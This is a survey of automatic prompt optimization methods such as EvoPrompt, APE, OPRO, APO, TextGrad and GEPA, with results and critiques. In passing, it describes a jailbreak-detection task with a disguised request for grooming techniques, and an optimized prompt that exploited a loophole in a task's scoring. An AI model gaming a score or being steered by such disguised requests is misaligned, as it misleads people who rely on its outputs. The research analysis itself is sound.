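- **Parent 2:** Sort each text into one of two groups, positive or negative.
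- **After crossover:** Read the review and sort it as positive or negative.
- **After mutation:** Study the review and label its tone positive or negative.

The child prompt takes the mention of a review from one parent and the labels from the other. Splicing the two texts at random would usually produce nonsense, but a language model can combine them into a coherent sentence.

The population has ten prompts, some handwritten and some generated by a model. In each of ten rounds, the search creates ten children, adds them to the population and keeps the best ten of the twenty. It picks parents by roulette-wheel selection, which means that a prompt with score $s_i$ has the probability

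$$p_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j}$$

of becoming a parent, where N is the size of the population. This favors good prompts only slightly when the scores are close. If ten prompts have scores spread evenly from 45 to 50, the best has a 10.5% chance and the worst 9.5%. It is no surprise, then, that picking parents entirely at random lowered the average on two test tasks only from 48.17 to 47.50.

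A second version of EvoPrompt imitates differential evolution, an algorithm for lists of numbers. The original algorithm takes the difference between two solutions, b and c, scales it by a factor F and adds it to a third solution, giving a + F(b − c). It then mixes the result with an existing solution x and replaces x if the mixture scores higher. In the text version, the model:

1. finds the parts in which two randomly chosen prompts differ;
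2. rewrites only those parts;
3. works the new parts into the best prompt found so far;
4. crosses the result with the prompt that it may replace.

The model leaves alone anything two surviving prompts share, on the theory that it is probably useful. On a task of telling subjective from objective sentences, this version scored 75.55%, compared with 69.87% when the model could rewrite every part. On a text simplification task, letting the model rewrite every part lowered the score by less than half a point.

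Handwritten instructions averaged 71.07% across seven classification datasets, with the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca as the target model. The genetic version raised this to 76.25% and the differential version to 77.05%. Some of the best prompts were odd. The best one for rating film reviews on a five-point scale began "Have your friend evaluate the movie they had just seen". The best one for sorting questions by type called for answers "understandable for non-native English speakers", which has nothing to do with the task, yet it scored 68.0% against 50.6% for the handwritten instruction. Alpaca also received one solved example per label, so it could learn the format from those even when the instruction was confusing.

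Crossover can combine information from several prompts, but it does not add any from the labeled examples. In *CAPO*, Zehle, Schlager and colleagues (2025) ran EvoPrompt's genetic version on Llama 3.3 70B with generic seed prompts that contained no information about the task. When the task was sorting news articles into four topics, accuracy stayed at 23.2%, about the level of guessing, because the target model never gave a valid label. With seed prompts written for the task, accuracy reached 88.7%. On school mathematics problems, the generic prompts did slightly better than the specific ones (53.5% against 50.9%), probably because each problem already includes the question to answer.

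### What later evolutionary methods kept

CAPO keeps the population and still uses a language model for crossover and mutation. It chooses parents at random, adds solved examples to the prompts and includes a description of the task in its requests to the proposal model. With that description, it reached 89.3% on the news task even when it started from generic prompts. Without the examples and its two cost-saving features, it scored about the same as EvoPrompt on the mathematics problems, so its large advantage there did not come from better crossover or mutation. *MO-CAPO* (Büssing, Schlager and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same evolutionary strategy but returns a set of prompts that balance accuracy and running cost differently. *Progressive Content Refinement with Decaying Reward Joint LinUCB* (2026) reuses the steps of EvoPrompt's differential-evolution version almost word for word.

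Other researchers kept the population of prompts but replaced the blind rewording. In *DelvePO*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object that a random mutation can remove a useful part of a prompt, such as the role it assigns to the model, and that EvoPrompt cannot restore it. DelvePO divides prompts into named components and records which changes to each one helped. GEPA, by Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), makes a bigger change by having its proposal model read a record of what the target model did, and feedback on the results, before it rewrites a prompt. *APEX* describes evolutionary search with this kind of written feedback as the most effective approach to emerge.

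The case for crossover is weaker. GEPA works on systems that make several model calls, each with its own prompt, and its optional merge operation combines the best versions of these prompts from two lines of descent. Merging raised the average score by 1.14 points with GPT-4.1 mini as the target but lowered it by 2.45 with Qwen3 8B. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured merging and rewriting from feedback separately on five tasks. Rewriting improved the validation score more than merging did on every task with both models, and with Qwen3 8B its average gain was about ten times as large. Merging helped in some settings, but the best setting changed between tasks and even between repeated runs.

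LinkedIn uses a search with both mutation and crossover for its customer support system, and *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports results with each one removed. After two generations, average accuracy on a routing task had risen from 62.6% to 68.0% with both, to 64.0% without mutation and to 63.3% without crossover. However, the test had only 30 examples, so the best prompt's improvement from 66.7% to 73.3% was two more correct answers.

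Crossover may also need information about how each parent prompt performed. *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2026) gives the model a record of which problems each parent handled best before the model edits the strongest one. EvoPrompt provides only the wording of the parents, so its model has to choose which parts to keep without performance data.

Using feedback to revise prompts can make them too long, a problem that paraphrasing largely avoids. *ESPO* (2026) criticizes evolutionary methods for adding rules and caveats round after round until the prompts become bloated. It replaces the evolutionary search with separate stages of diagnosis, proposal and selection. This method averaged 74.67% on seven benchmarks, against 70.91% for GEPA, with prompts 47% shorter.

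## APE: having a model write instructions from examples

APE starts from labeled examples instead of an existing prompt. It has a language model write many instructions that might fit the examples, then keeps the one that works best.

### Treating an instruction as a program

The idea comes from program synthesis, in which software searches for a program that meets a specification, such as a list of inputs and outputs. If 2 should give 4, 3 should give 9 and 5 should give 25, a synthesis system might find a program that squares its input. The first pair alone would also fit a program that doubles its input, so the system needs enough examples to tell the two apart.

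Zhou and colleagues treat an instruction as a program written in English, and the target model as the computer that runs it. Earlier synthesis systems kept the search manageable by restricting the kinds of programs they considered. APE relies on a language model for this, because a model that has just read some examples tends to write instructions that could have produced them. Formally, the model draws an instruction ρ approximately from

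$$P(\rho \mid \mathcal{D},\ f(\rho)\ \text{is high})$$

which is the probability of each instruction given the examples D and the fact that the instruction scores well. The model needs no extra training. The prompt expresses the condition as a little story about a friend who read an instruction and wrote the right outputs.

### Two templates

APE can place the missing instruction at the end of this story or near the beginning. The table shows both versions for forming plurals, with invented examples and results.

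| | Forward template | Reverse template |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "I gave a friend an instruction and five inputs" | "I instructed my friend to", followed by a gap |
| Examples | cat → cats, dog → dogs, box → boxes, city → cities, tree → trees | The same |
| Where the model writes | At the end, after "The instruction was" | In the gap |
| Possible result | to write the plural of each word | make each word plural |

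The forward template works with almost any language model because the model only has to continue the text. The reverse template requires a model that can fill gaps, such as the T5 model used in GPS, but it can place the instruction at the start of a passage, where instructions usually appear. A weakness of one gap-filling model, GLM-130B, was that it had learned to fill gaps with very short text. On a task of picking which of two sentences states the cause, its best instruction was "read each sentence aloud", which scored 48%.

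If the examples had been only cat, dog and tree, "add an s" would have fitted them as well as "write the plural". With box and city in the list, a capable model is less likely to propose "add an s". If it does, the scoring stage should catch the mistake, because that instruction fails on other words.

The forward template leaves traces in the instructions it produces, but the target model seems to cope with them. The best instruction for writing numbers as words was 'probably something like "Convert this number to words."', and it scored 100%. When *BayesPO* reproduced APE in 2026, several of the resulting instructions still began with "The instruction was to".

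### The default procedure

In its standard form, APE works as follows:

1. It draws a few solved examples from the training data (five in the main experiment).
2. The proposal model completes the template about 50 times, choosing its words partly at random, so the candidates differ.
3. The target model tries each candidate on labeled examples, and a staged filter drops weak candidates early to save calls.
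4. The program returns the candidate with the highest score.

Zhou and colleagues compared two scores for an instruction. Execution accuracy is the share of correct answers. The other score is the average log probability, log P(A | ρ, Q), that the target model assigns to the correct answer A given instruction ρ and input Q.

Suppose the input is "goose", and the model answers "gooses" instead of "geese" under two different instructions. Execution accuracy is zero for both. But if the model gave "geese" a probability of 0.40 under the first instruction and 0.05 under the second, the log probabilities are −0.92 and −3.00, so scoring by log probability favors the first. Zhou and colleagues expected such fine distinctions to help when most candidate instructions are poor.

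They tested this by having InstructGPT write 250 instructions for each of 24 tasks and checking how closely each score's ranking of the instructions matched their ranking by test accuracy. Execution accuracy matched better and became the default. The closer match is not very surprising, since test accuracy also counts correct answers. GrIPS, however, did better with a score based on probabilities, perhaps because its candidates differ by only one edit and often lead to the same answers.

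After the first batch, an optional loop keeps the best candidates and asks the model to "generate a variation of the following instruction while keeping the semantic meaning". On a task of turning active sentences into passive ones, the quality of the candidates leveled off after about three rounds. Across six tasks, the loop helped slightly where APE had trailed the human instructions and made little difference elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues judged the gain too small to justify the added complexity. Like GPS, the loop cannot correct an instruction that describes the wrong task, because its paraphrases are meant to keep the meaning.

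### Results against human instructions

The main test used 24 small tasks that Honovich and colleagues had published earlier in 2022, such as finding a word's first letter, translating a word and judging a film review. Zhou and colleagues used InstructGPT as the target model and ran each search five times. APE's instructions had an interquartile mean score of 0.810, against 0.749 for human-written instructions. The interquartile mean drops the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest, which limits the effect of extreme tasks.

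Zhou and colleagues report that APE equaled or beat the human instructions on all 24 tasks, but elsewhere in the paper they describe it as worse than humans on two of them, so "equaled" must allow for small deficits. On the rhyming task, APE's winning instruction exploited a loophole in the scoring. The human instructions were correct descriptions of the tasks, while APE tested about 50 candidates and picked the best, so part of its advantage may come from selection rather than better writing.

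The instructions below show what a model can and can't infer from five examples. Zhou and colleagues chose them by test accuracy, so the scores are somewhat optimistic.

| Task | Best instruction from APE | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Form the plural | "pluralize the word" | 100 |
| Pick the sentence that states the cause | "write the sentence that comes first chronologically" | 84 |
| Find all words starting with a given letter | "find the first word that starts with the letter given in brackets" | 68 |
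| Rate the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5 | Choose one of four grades, from "definitely not" to "almost perfectly" | 36 |

The second instruction replaces a question about causes with a simpler one about time, which is useful because causes come before effects. The third asks for one word when the task requires every matching word, an easy mistake if most of the examples contain a single match. The similarity task's real scale has six grades, so five examples cannot show them all.

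Zhou and colleagues also tested APE on 21 harder tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. They selected tasks for which one clear human instruction covered every example, and used the reverse template. APE beat the human instruction on 13 tasks, tied on four and lost on four. The "17 out of 21" in the paper's abstract combines the wins and ties.

On the scale used there, 0 is random guessing and 100 is expert human performance. The average score over the 21 tasks rose from 16.0 to 21.9. A third of the total gain came from one task, counting objects, where the score rose from 2 to 44. The largest loss was on a task about humorous misspellings of names, where the score fell from 1.3 to −14.7. With either kind of instruction, InstructGPT scored far below expert level on most of these tasks.

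APE's best-known result is a phrase for reasoning problems. Kojima and colleagues had found that InstructGPT solved far more arithmetic problems when its answer began with "Let's think step by step". Zhou and colleagues used that phrase to generate worked solutions, threw out the wrong ones, and searched for a phrase starting with "Let's" that made the correct solutions most probable. The search found "Let's work this out in a step by step way to be sure we ..."

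The new phrase raised accuracy from 78.7% to 82.0% on MultiArith, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 40.7% to 43.0% on GSM8K, a similar set. These gains are small compared with that of the original phrase, which had raised accuracy on MultiArith from 17.7% to 78.7%. The new phrase did better than the original on only 6 of the 12 reasoning tasks that Zhou and colleagues tried.

### Stronger models and more samples

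Zhou and colleagues tested how the choice of model affects the quality of the instructions by having eight OpenAI models write 250 each. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions wrote better ones. Every instruction the best model wrote for forming plurals worked reasonably well, but half of its instructions for finding words by their first letter were off-topic.

Sampling more candidates partly makes up for a weak proposal model. If a share *p* of its instructions are good, the chance of at least one good one among *n* is

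$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With *p* at 5%, this chance is 19% for four samples, 92% for 50 and almost 100% for 128. The formula fits Zhou and colleagues' results when they raised the number of samples from 4 to 128 on six tasks. Accuracy kept rising, but by less and less, and reached the human level at 64 samples. They made 50 the default. Even the small models wrote some good instructions, so with all eight models APE beat the earlier method of Honovich and colleagues, which writes a single instruction without testing alternatives.

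### What the examples provide and what they leave out

If the examples include labeled sarcastic tweets, the proposal model may use the pattern in them to write the rule that GrIPS could not add.

But the model writes its instructions from only a few examples and gets no feedback about which inputs they fail on. If all 50 candidates miss the same rule, scoring them won't add it. This is a bigger problem for tasks with vague boundaries between labels, where no single sentence describes the rule, than it is for plurals.

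Xiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-MII*, retested APE on 90 such classification datasets with two newer but small models. The methods could use up to 100 labeled examples per dataset. The scores below are macro-F1, an average that weights rare and common labels equally, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction that only lists the labels | 25.3 | 30.3 |
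| APE | 28.8 | 35.6 |
| One instruction from a new template, no search | 33.6 | 37.1 |
| One instruction from a model trained to write them | 40.5 | 42.4 |
| The examples themselves in the prompt | 43.0 | 48.2 |

APE gained only 3.5 and 5.3 points over the bare list of labels, although it used about 2,000 model calls per dataset. A single untested instruction generated with a new template did better. The Qwen version of this template asks the model to explain what each label means, give general decision rules and point out common pitfalls, which is far more guidance than "The instruction was" provides. APE still scored lower than the single instruction when it used the same template, so the template's wording explains only part of the gap. Llama and Qwen each did better with a different template.

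The trained model had learned from more than 3,000 other datasets, with a reward for instructions that worked. Its instructions gave specific criteria and keywords, while the untrained model's gave vague advice about tone and language. On these datasets, the quality of the model's instructions seems to matter more than their number. Still, putting the examples themselves in the prompt worked best, though it made the prompt about 12,000 tokens long.

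### OPRO: showing the model earlier scores

APE's proposal model never finds out how its instructions performed. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, changed this with a method called Optimization by PROmpting, or OPRO. At each step, the proposal model receives a prompt with three main parts:

- the best 20 instructions so far with their scores, in order from lowest to highest;
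- three solved examples, with a mark where the instruction will go;
- a request for a new instruction that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible.

The program runs this prompt eight times to get eight new instructions, scores them and adds them to the record. It then builds a new prompt from the updated record and repeats this, for 200 steps by default. The model can write a new instruction based on what the high-scoring ones have in common, whereas in APE's optional loop it has to preserve the meaning of an earlier instruction.

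The table tracks one search on GSM8K. The target model was PaLM 2-L, a Google model that was not trained to follow instructions. An instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2-L wrote the candidate instructions.

| Step | Instruction | Accuracy on the score set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Let's solve the problem | 60.5 |
| 2 | Let's think carefully about the problem and solve it together. | 63.2 |
| 4 | Let's break it down! | 71.3 |
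| 5 | Let's calculate our way to the solution! | 73.9 |
| 6 | Let's do the math! | 78.2 |
| 107 | Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step. | 80.2 |

OPRO made nearly all of its improvement in the first six steps, after at most 48 new instructions. Yang and colleagues also had the same model write 50 instructions in a single batch, much as APE does. None of them beat the starting instruction, which scored 60.8% on the test set, while OPRO's "Let's do the math!" scored 76.3%. On a task about sports, the best instruction from a single batch scored 80.0%, and OPRO reached 84.5% after four steps.

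This seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, who gained little from further rounds. The tasks probably explain some of the difference. The examples for plurals make the rule obvious, so a first batch can easily contain a good instruction. Mathematics problems and their answers don't indicate that "Let's do the math!" will work better than "Let's solve the problem". Only the scores show that, and APE's loop does not give them to the proposal model.

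Yang and colleagues also varied the prompt given to the proposal model. Hiding the scores or leaving out the solved examples led to worse instructions, but ten examples were no better than three. Listing the best instructions last worked better than listing them first or in random order, perhaps because a model's output tends to resemble the most recent text in its prompt.

The final instructions beat "Let's think step by step" by more than five points on 19 of 23 difficult BIG-Bench tasks with PaLM 2-L, and on 15 with text-bison, another Google model. The gains on GSM8K depended heavily on the target model. With PaLM 2-L, the best instruction scored 80.2% on the test set, against 71.8% for the step-by-step phrase. With text-bison, it scored 68.5% against 64.4%, and two of the four proposal models produced nothing better than the phrase. APE's longer reasoning phrase scored 58.8% with PaLM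 2-L, so its advantage on InstructGPT did not transfer to that model.

OPRO depends on good instructions sharing features the model can recognize, but they don't always. With PaLM 2-L, "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines the two, scored only 49.4%. In the CAPO paper, Zehle and colleagues suggest that this unpredictability may be a weakness of any method that asks a model to improve a prompt.

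### Later tests of OPRO

Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr (2024), in *Revisiting OPRO*, repeated the GSM8K experiment with five models, each writing instructions for itself.

| Model | Step-by-step phrase (%) | Phrase and two solved examples (%) | OPRO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 24.26 | 24.87 | 29.81 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.52 | 38.13 | 32.13 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 32.75 | 37.15 | 31.24 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 39.35 | 48.67 | 27.98 |
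| Gemini-Pro | 71.29 | 69.67 | 76.92 |

They conclude that small models cannot optimize their own prompts. The results support a weaker claim, since OPRO helped the smallest LLaMA model and hurt the largest most. Its best instruction for both was "The correlation is present", which has no obvious connection with arithmetic. The results also depended heavily on the request that people write for the proposal model. Four versions of this request gave LLaMA-2 13B final scores between 10.39% and 31.24%, so people using OPRO still have to write a prompt by hand, but for the proposal model instead of the task.

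Results with newer mid-sized models are better but uneven. In the CAPO experiments, compared with the average starting instruction, OPRO raised average accuracy on five datasets by 4.2 points for Llama 3.3 70B, 4.4 for Qwen2.5 32B and 8.7 for Mistral Small 24B. In *promptolution*, Zehle, Heiß and colleagues (2025) ran OPRO on Gemma 3 27B with a budget of one million tokens. It raised accuracy in rating film reviews from 44.6% to 56.0% but lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 78.1% to 69.7%.

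*LLM-AutoDiff* (2025) still supports keeping a record of earlier attempts. In its experiments, searches with a running list of the best prompts did consistently better than searches with little or no history. However, models don't always make good use of such a list. In *SemanticOpt* (2025) tests on optimization problems other than prompt writing, GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.5 27B often made strong first proposals but struggled to keep improving on them.

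How much the proposal model can learn from a score may depend on the model. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) describes a test on PUPA, a benchmark that rewards answers for being useful without leaking private information. GPT-5 reached 93.1% when it received separate judgments of quality and leakage. With only the combined score, it reached 85.3%, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached 93.3%. Both models could also read the target model's answers to individual examples, which OPRO does not provide, so the result is not evidence that a list of prompts and scores is enough.

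Yang and colleagues tried replacing OPRO's random examples with ones that earlier instructions got wrong. The results were similar, and they concluded that the errors alone did not show the model why the answers were wrong. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, gave GPT-5.5 much more information, with full records of failed attempts to find software vulnerabilities and descriptions of what those attempts had missed. They call this "OPRO-style", but it has no list of scored prompts. A single round of rewriting brought no confirmed gain for any of three models. The two tests had only 40 and 49 cases, too few to distinguish a modest improvement from chance.

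## APO: rewriting a prompt from written criticism of its errors

APE gives its proposal model solved examples, and OPRO adds scores. Of the three methods, only APO has the model generate a description of the errors before it generates a new prompt.

### One round of rewriting

With the settings that Pryzant and colleagues used, APO turns one prompt into many as follows:

1. The target model answers 64 labeled examples with the current prompt, and the program collects the errors.
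2. The program shows four of the errors to the proposal model, which writes four reasons why the prompt could have failed on them.
3. For each reason, the proposal model rewrites the prompt once.
4. The model paraphrases each rewritten prompt twice.

One group of four errors therefore produces four rewritten prompts and eight paraphrases, or 12 candidates. The program randomly keeps eight candidates per parent, then uses a bandit rule to choose four prompts for the next round. The search runs for six rounds.

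Steps 2 and 3 each use a meta-prompt, a prompt used to make a model work on another prompt. Its wording is the same for every task. The feedback meta-prompt contains the current prompt and the errors, with a request for reasons "why the prompt could have gotten these examples wrong". The rewriting meta-prompt repeats the prompt and the errors, and adds one of the reasons after the words "the problem with this prompt is that". It ends with the statement that "I wrote" a certain number of "different improved prompts", so the model continues the text by writing them.

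This wording treats the prompt as the cause of the errors, although a label may be wrong or an example too hard for the target model. It also presents each reason as a fact, without telling the model that it can reject a bad one.

### From an error to a new prompt

Ethos is a dataset of online comments labeled for hate speech. The seed prompt was "Is the following text hate speech?" In one comment, the writer complains that a criminal in New Zealand will get at most 27 years in prison, and sarcastically asks whether Muslim lives don't matter. The target model answered "yes", but the correct label is "no".

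The proposal model wrote that the prompt assumes hate speech is always explicit and direct, but this comment is sarcastic and indirect. It then rewrote the prompt to ask whether the text targets a group because of religion, gender or other personal characteristics.

The diagnosis doesn't fit the error very well. A model that looked only for explicit hate speech would miss some of it, but this one labeled a comment as hate speech when it wasn't. The new prompt doesn't mention sarcasm or indirect language. Pryzant and colleagues say the model did not use the feedback properly and relied on its own knowledge to redefine hate speech. The new prompt could still score higher than the old one, because a definition may help with other comments.

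Their examples from the other three tasks have different problems:

| Task | Reason the model gave for an error | Rewritten prompt | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak: spot attempts to get around an AI system's rules | The prompt focuses too narrowly on jailbreak attacks | Decide whether a message is related to child grooming | This is a different task |
| Liar: spot false statements | The prompt ignores the speaker's possible bias or agenda | Decide whether the statement is true (Yes) or false (No), considering sources and bias | The labels are reversed, since "Yes" originally meant a lie |
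| Sarcasm: spot sarcastic Arabic tweets | The prompt is not specific enough and gives no context | Decide whether the tweet ridicules someone in a satirical manner | The reason is too vague to guide the rewriting |

In the Jailbreak example, a user asked for a list of common grooming techniques "for my school project", and the target model failed to recognize this as an attack. From this one error, APO produced a prompt that was only about grooming. That prompt should score badly as long as the score set contains other kinds of attack. The Liar prompt, which reverses the labels, should also score badly. APO therefore relies on scoring to remove prompts that come from bad feedback. The four examples are illustrations, so they don't show how often the feedback goes wrong.

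### Gains on four classification tasks

Pryzant and colleagues tested APO on these four tasks with gpt-3.5-turbo. They used 50 examples per task for development and 150 for testing, and averaged the results over three trials. APO raised F1 over the seed prompts by 15.3% on average and by up to 31%. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because each result is the best test score among the prompts left at the end of the search. The seed prompts were also quick drafts, which left plenty of room for improvement.

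They also ran APO with other OpenAI models on two of the tasks:

| Model | F1 on Sarcasm | F1 on Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| InstructGPT | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The three models trained with human feedback did much better than GPT-3, which Pryzant and colleagues attribute to better reasoning. But the table doesn't include the seed prompts' scores, so it doesn't show whether the stronger models wrote better criticism or were just better at spotting sarcasm and attacks with any prompt.

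Cui, Nandyalam and colleagues reran APO on later models in *Momentum-Aided Natural Language Gradient Descent for Prompt Optimization* (2024). With an October 2024 version of gpt-3.5-turbo, APO raised F1 from 0.475 to 0.58 on Liar and from 0.90 to 0.965 on Ethos. With GPT-4o mini, it raised F1 from 0.52 to 0.64 on Liar, but only from 0.975 to 0.985 on Ethos, where the seed prompt was already almost perfect. They could not reproduce the scores of up to 0.67 that Pryzant and colleagues had reported on Liar.

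### How far the comparison with gradient descent holds

Gradient descent changes a model's parameters θ by the rule

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta)$$

The loss L measures how wrong the model's answers are. The gradient ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the rule moves the parameters the opposite way, and the step size α sets how far they move. For a small enough step,

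$$L(\theta_{\text{new}}) \approx L(\theta) - \alpha \lVert \nabla L(\theta) \rVert^2$$

so the loss on that batch of examples falls unless the gradient is zero. APO has a counterpart for most of these parts, but nothing that guarantees an improvement.

| Gradient descent | APO | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The errors that the model reads | The model sees a few errors and no measure of how bad the prompt is overall |
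| Direction | The written reason | The reason may be false |
| Step | The rewritten prompt | The model may ignore the reason |
| Step size | None | The model decides how much to change |

Pryzant and colleagues suggested that different meta-prompts could ask for large or small edits, but left this for later work. Written criticism also may not identify the words at fault, whereas a gradient has a value for every parameter. *Local Prompt Optimization* (2025) adds a step in which the model marks the parts of the prompt that need editing before it rewrites them.

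Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested whether feedback works like a gradient. If it did, wrong answers in the training examples should lead to much worse prompts. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on expert-level science questions, logic puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with invented operations, and found no significant loss of accuracy from wrong answers on any of the three datasets. Even after 100 rounds with wrong answers, the prompts did not lead the model to give those answers.

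Their explanation is that the feedback mostly leads to general advice, such as to reason step by step or to keep an answer within the length limit, and rarely to a lesson from one question. The experiments could reliably detect only large effects, so wrong answers may still do some harm. Wrong answers would probably matter more in APO's original tasks, where the labels are the only guide to what a dataset counts as hate speech or a jailbreak.

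One of the best prompts for the logic puzzles came from false feedback. A puzzle's correct answer can be "unknown", but Claude gave this answer too often. In one search, a second model judged Claude's answers without seeing the correct ones. It wrongly claimed that a puzzle with an undetermined part had a definite solution, and the feedback then described all such puzzles as having definite answers. The resulting prompt told Claude never to accept "unknown" prematurely. Accuracy rose because "unknown" is rarely correct, but the prompt discourages that answer even when it is right. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that the feedback behind a prompt was true.

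### Whether models find the real cause of an error

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?*, argue that a model's explanations of errors tend to be guesses based on its prior knowledge of the task. They had GPT-4 write prompts for gpt-3.5-turbo and Llama 2 70B on four BIG-Bench tasks. All the methods used the same kind of starting prompts and the same search, and APO had no consistent advantage over APE's paraphrasing loop.

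To test whether the errors mattered, they flipped the target model's answers so that correct ones looked like mistakes, then asked GPT-4 to explain these fake errors. With Llama 2 as the target, APO did about as well with fake errors as with real ones on three tasks, and slightly worse with fake ones on an object-counting task.

They then had GPT-4 sort the feedback on the counting task by topic. The main topics were much the same for Llama 2's real errors, its fake errors and gpt-3.5-turbo's real errors. One frequent complaint, that the model might not count "a" or "an" as one, made up 12% to 23% of the feedback in each case and sometimes appeared when the prompt already covered the point. From the second round on, more than half of the feedback on a prompt repeated an earlier criticism of it.

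Repeated feedback may still be right, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, because the model may have found a real problem and failed to fix it. In another experiment, they ran APE's paraphrasing loop on the prompts that APO had rewritten in its first two rounds. On most tasks, the resulting prompts were better than those made by paraphrasing the starting prompts, and better than the best from APO alone. The feedback had therefore added something useful, but a single rewrite often didn't word it well.

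Part of the problem was that the target models often did not follow new instructions. GPT-4 inserted simple requests into the prompts, such as including the word "Alright" in the answer. In most rounds, Llama 2 followed these less than half the time and gpt-3.5-turbo less than 30% of the time. When Ma and colleagues added a worked example of how to follow every step of a prompt and refined the steps over two rounds, Llama 2's accuracy in counting objects rose from 48.5% to 88.5%. Without the worked example, the final prompt scored only 38.5%, even with an added instruction to follow it strictly.

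Later work supports parts of the objection, but not the conclusion that feedback is useless. Melcer and colleagues found that asking Claude to rephrase a prompt brought no significant gain. Asking it to improve the prompt, without examples, helped on the science questions and the arithmetic. Feedback from examples did better than this on the arithmetic, and also on the logic puzzles when the search accepted each new prompt without testing it.

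The feedback can also be positive. Cui, Nandyalam and colleagues tested a variant of APO that uses answers the model got right to describe what was good about the prompt. With gpt-3.5-turbo on Liar, F1 was 0.66 with positive feedback, 0.60 with criticism and 0.65 with both. With GPT-4o mini, the original APO did slightly better than this variant on Liar and equally well on two other datasets, so the advantage of positive feedback is uncertain.

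A correct diagnosis seems to matter more for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. *BenchTrace* (2026) tested whether models could recognize a failure, find the step where it happened and explain it. Agents that did all three correctly were significantly more likely to avoid the same failure later. Agents that found the right step but did not explain the failure correctly tended to avoid it less often.

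Some errors are easier to turn into instructions than others. In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026), some of the largest gains on questions that require combining facts from several documents followed feedback about concrete mistakes, such as picking out the wrong piece of text. Persistent mathematical errors often needed several revisions. These are correlations, so something other than the feedback may explain them.

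Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, compared 2,095 pairs of successive prompts to find which kinds of edits were associated with better or worse scores. All the prompts came from a method that does not use APO's kind of feedback. Only two of the 60 associations they tested remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, both on tasks that require following a sequence of steps. Adding irrelevant or redundant text was associated with a loss of 6.0 points, and asking the model to monitor its own reasoning with a gain of 6.2. Feedback can lead to useful general advice like the latter without diagnosing the errors accurately, which may be why poor feedback can still improve a prompt.

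### TextGrad: passing feedback back through a system

*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi et al., 2024) extended written feedback to systems with several connected steps. In the simplest case, a model answers a question and an evaluator judges the answer. Another model describes how the answer should change, then uses that criticism to describe how the prompt should change. A final call rewrites the prompt. In a larger system, the feedback passes back through the steps in the same way, with at most one extra model call for each connection.

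The method imitates the chain rule of calculus, which combines the effects of successive steps, though Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the gradients a metaphor. It can also improve things other than prompts, such as computer code, molecules and radiotherapy plans.

In the prompt experiments, GPT-4o wrote feedback for the cheaper gpt-3.5-turbo. Each search ran for 12 rounds with three examples per round and accepted a new prompt only if it improved the validation score. The last column below shows results for DSPy, a programming framework, which was used here to add as many as eight solved examples to the prompt.

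| Task | Step-by-step prompt (%) | TextGrad (%) | DSPy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 77.8 | 91.9 | 84.9 |
| Sorting words | 76.7 | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| GSM8K | 72.9 | 81.1 | 81.1 |

TextGrad's instructions alone matched or beat the solved examples. Its prompt for counting objects was an instruction to list each item with its quantity, add the numbers and check the total. This is good advice, but GPT-4o could probably have written it without seeing any errors.

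TextGrad has no built-in check that its feedback is valid. *TextualVerifier* (2025) adds one, in which a model breaks its reasoning into steps, writes several versions and takes a majority vote. This raised accuracy from 68.2% to 70.4% and required an average of 5.9 extra model calls.

### GEPA: learning from the full record of a run

APO shows the proposal model the input, the correct label and the wrong answer. GEPA adds the target system's reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. It can also include evaluator feedback, such as a compiler error or a list of unmet requirements. This extra information makes the cause of a failure easier to identify.

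As Agrawal and colleagues describe it, GEPA starts with a pool that contains only the original system and repeats these steps:

1. Choose a version of the system from the pool.
2. Run it on a small batch of training tasks and record what happens.
3. Have a model read the record and rewrite one of the system's prompts.
4. Run the new version on the same batch, and discard it if the score does not improve.
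5. Otherwise, add it to the pool and score it on the whole validation set.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the version with the highest average validation score.

In step 1, GEPA uses what it calls a Pareto set. This contains every version that has the best score on at least one validation task, except those that another version beats on some tasks and matches on all the rest. In this invented example, a tick means a correct answer:

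| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Version B | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Version C | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |

GEPA leaves out C because A solves every task that C solves, plus task 3. A has a top score on three tasks and B on two, so GEPA picks A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. A greedy search would always build on A and lose whatever in B helps with task 4.

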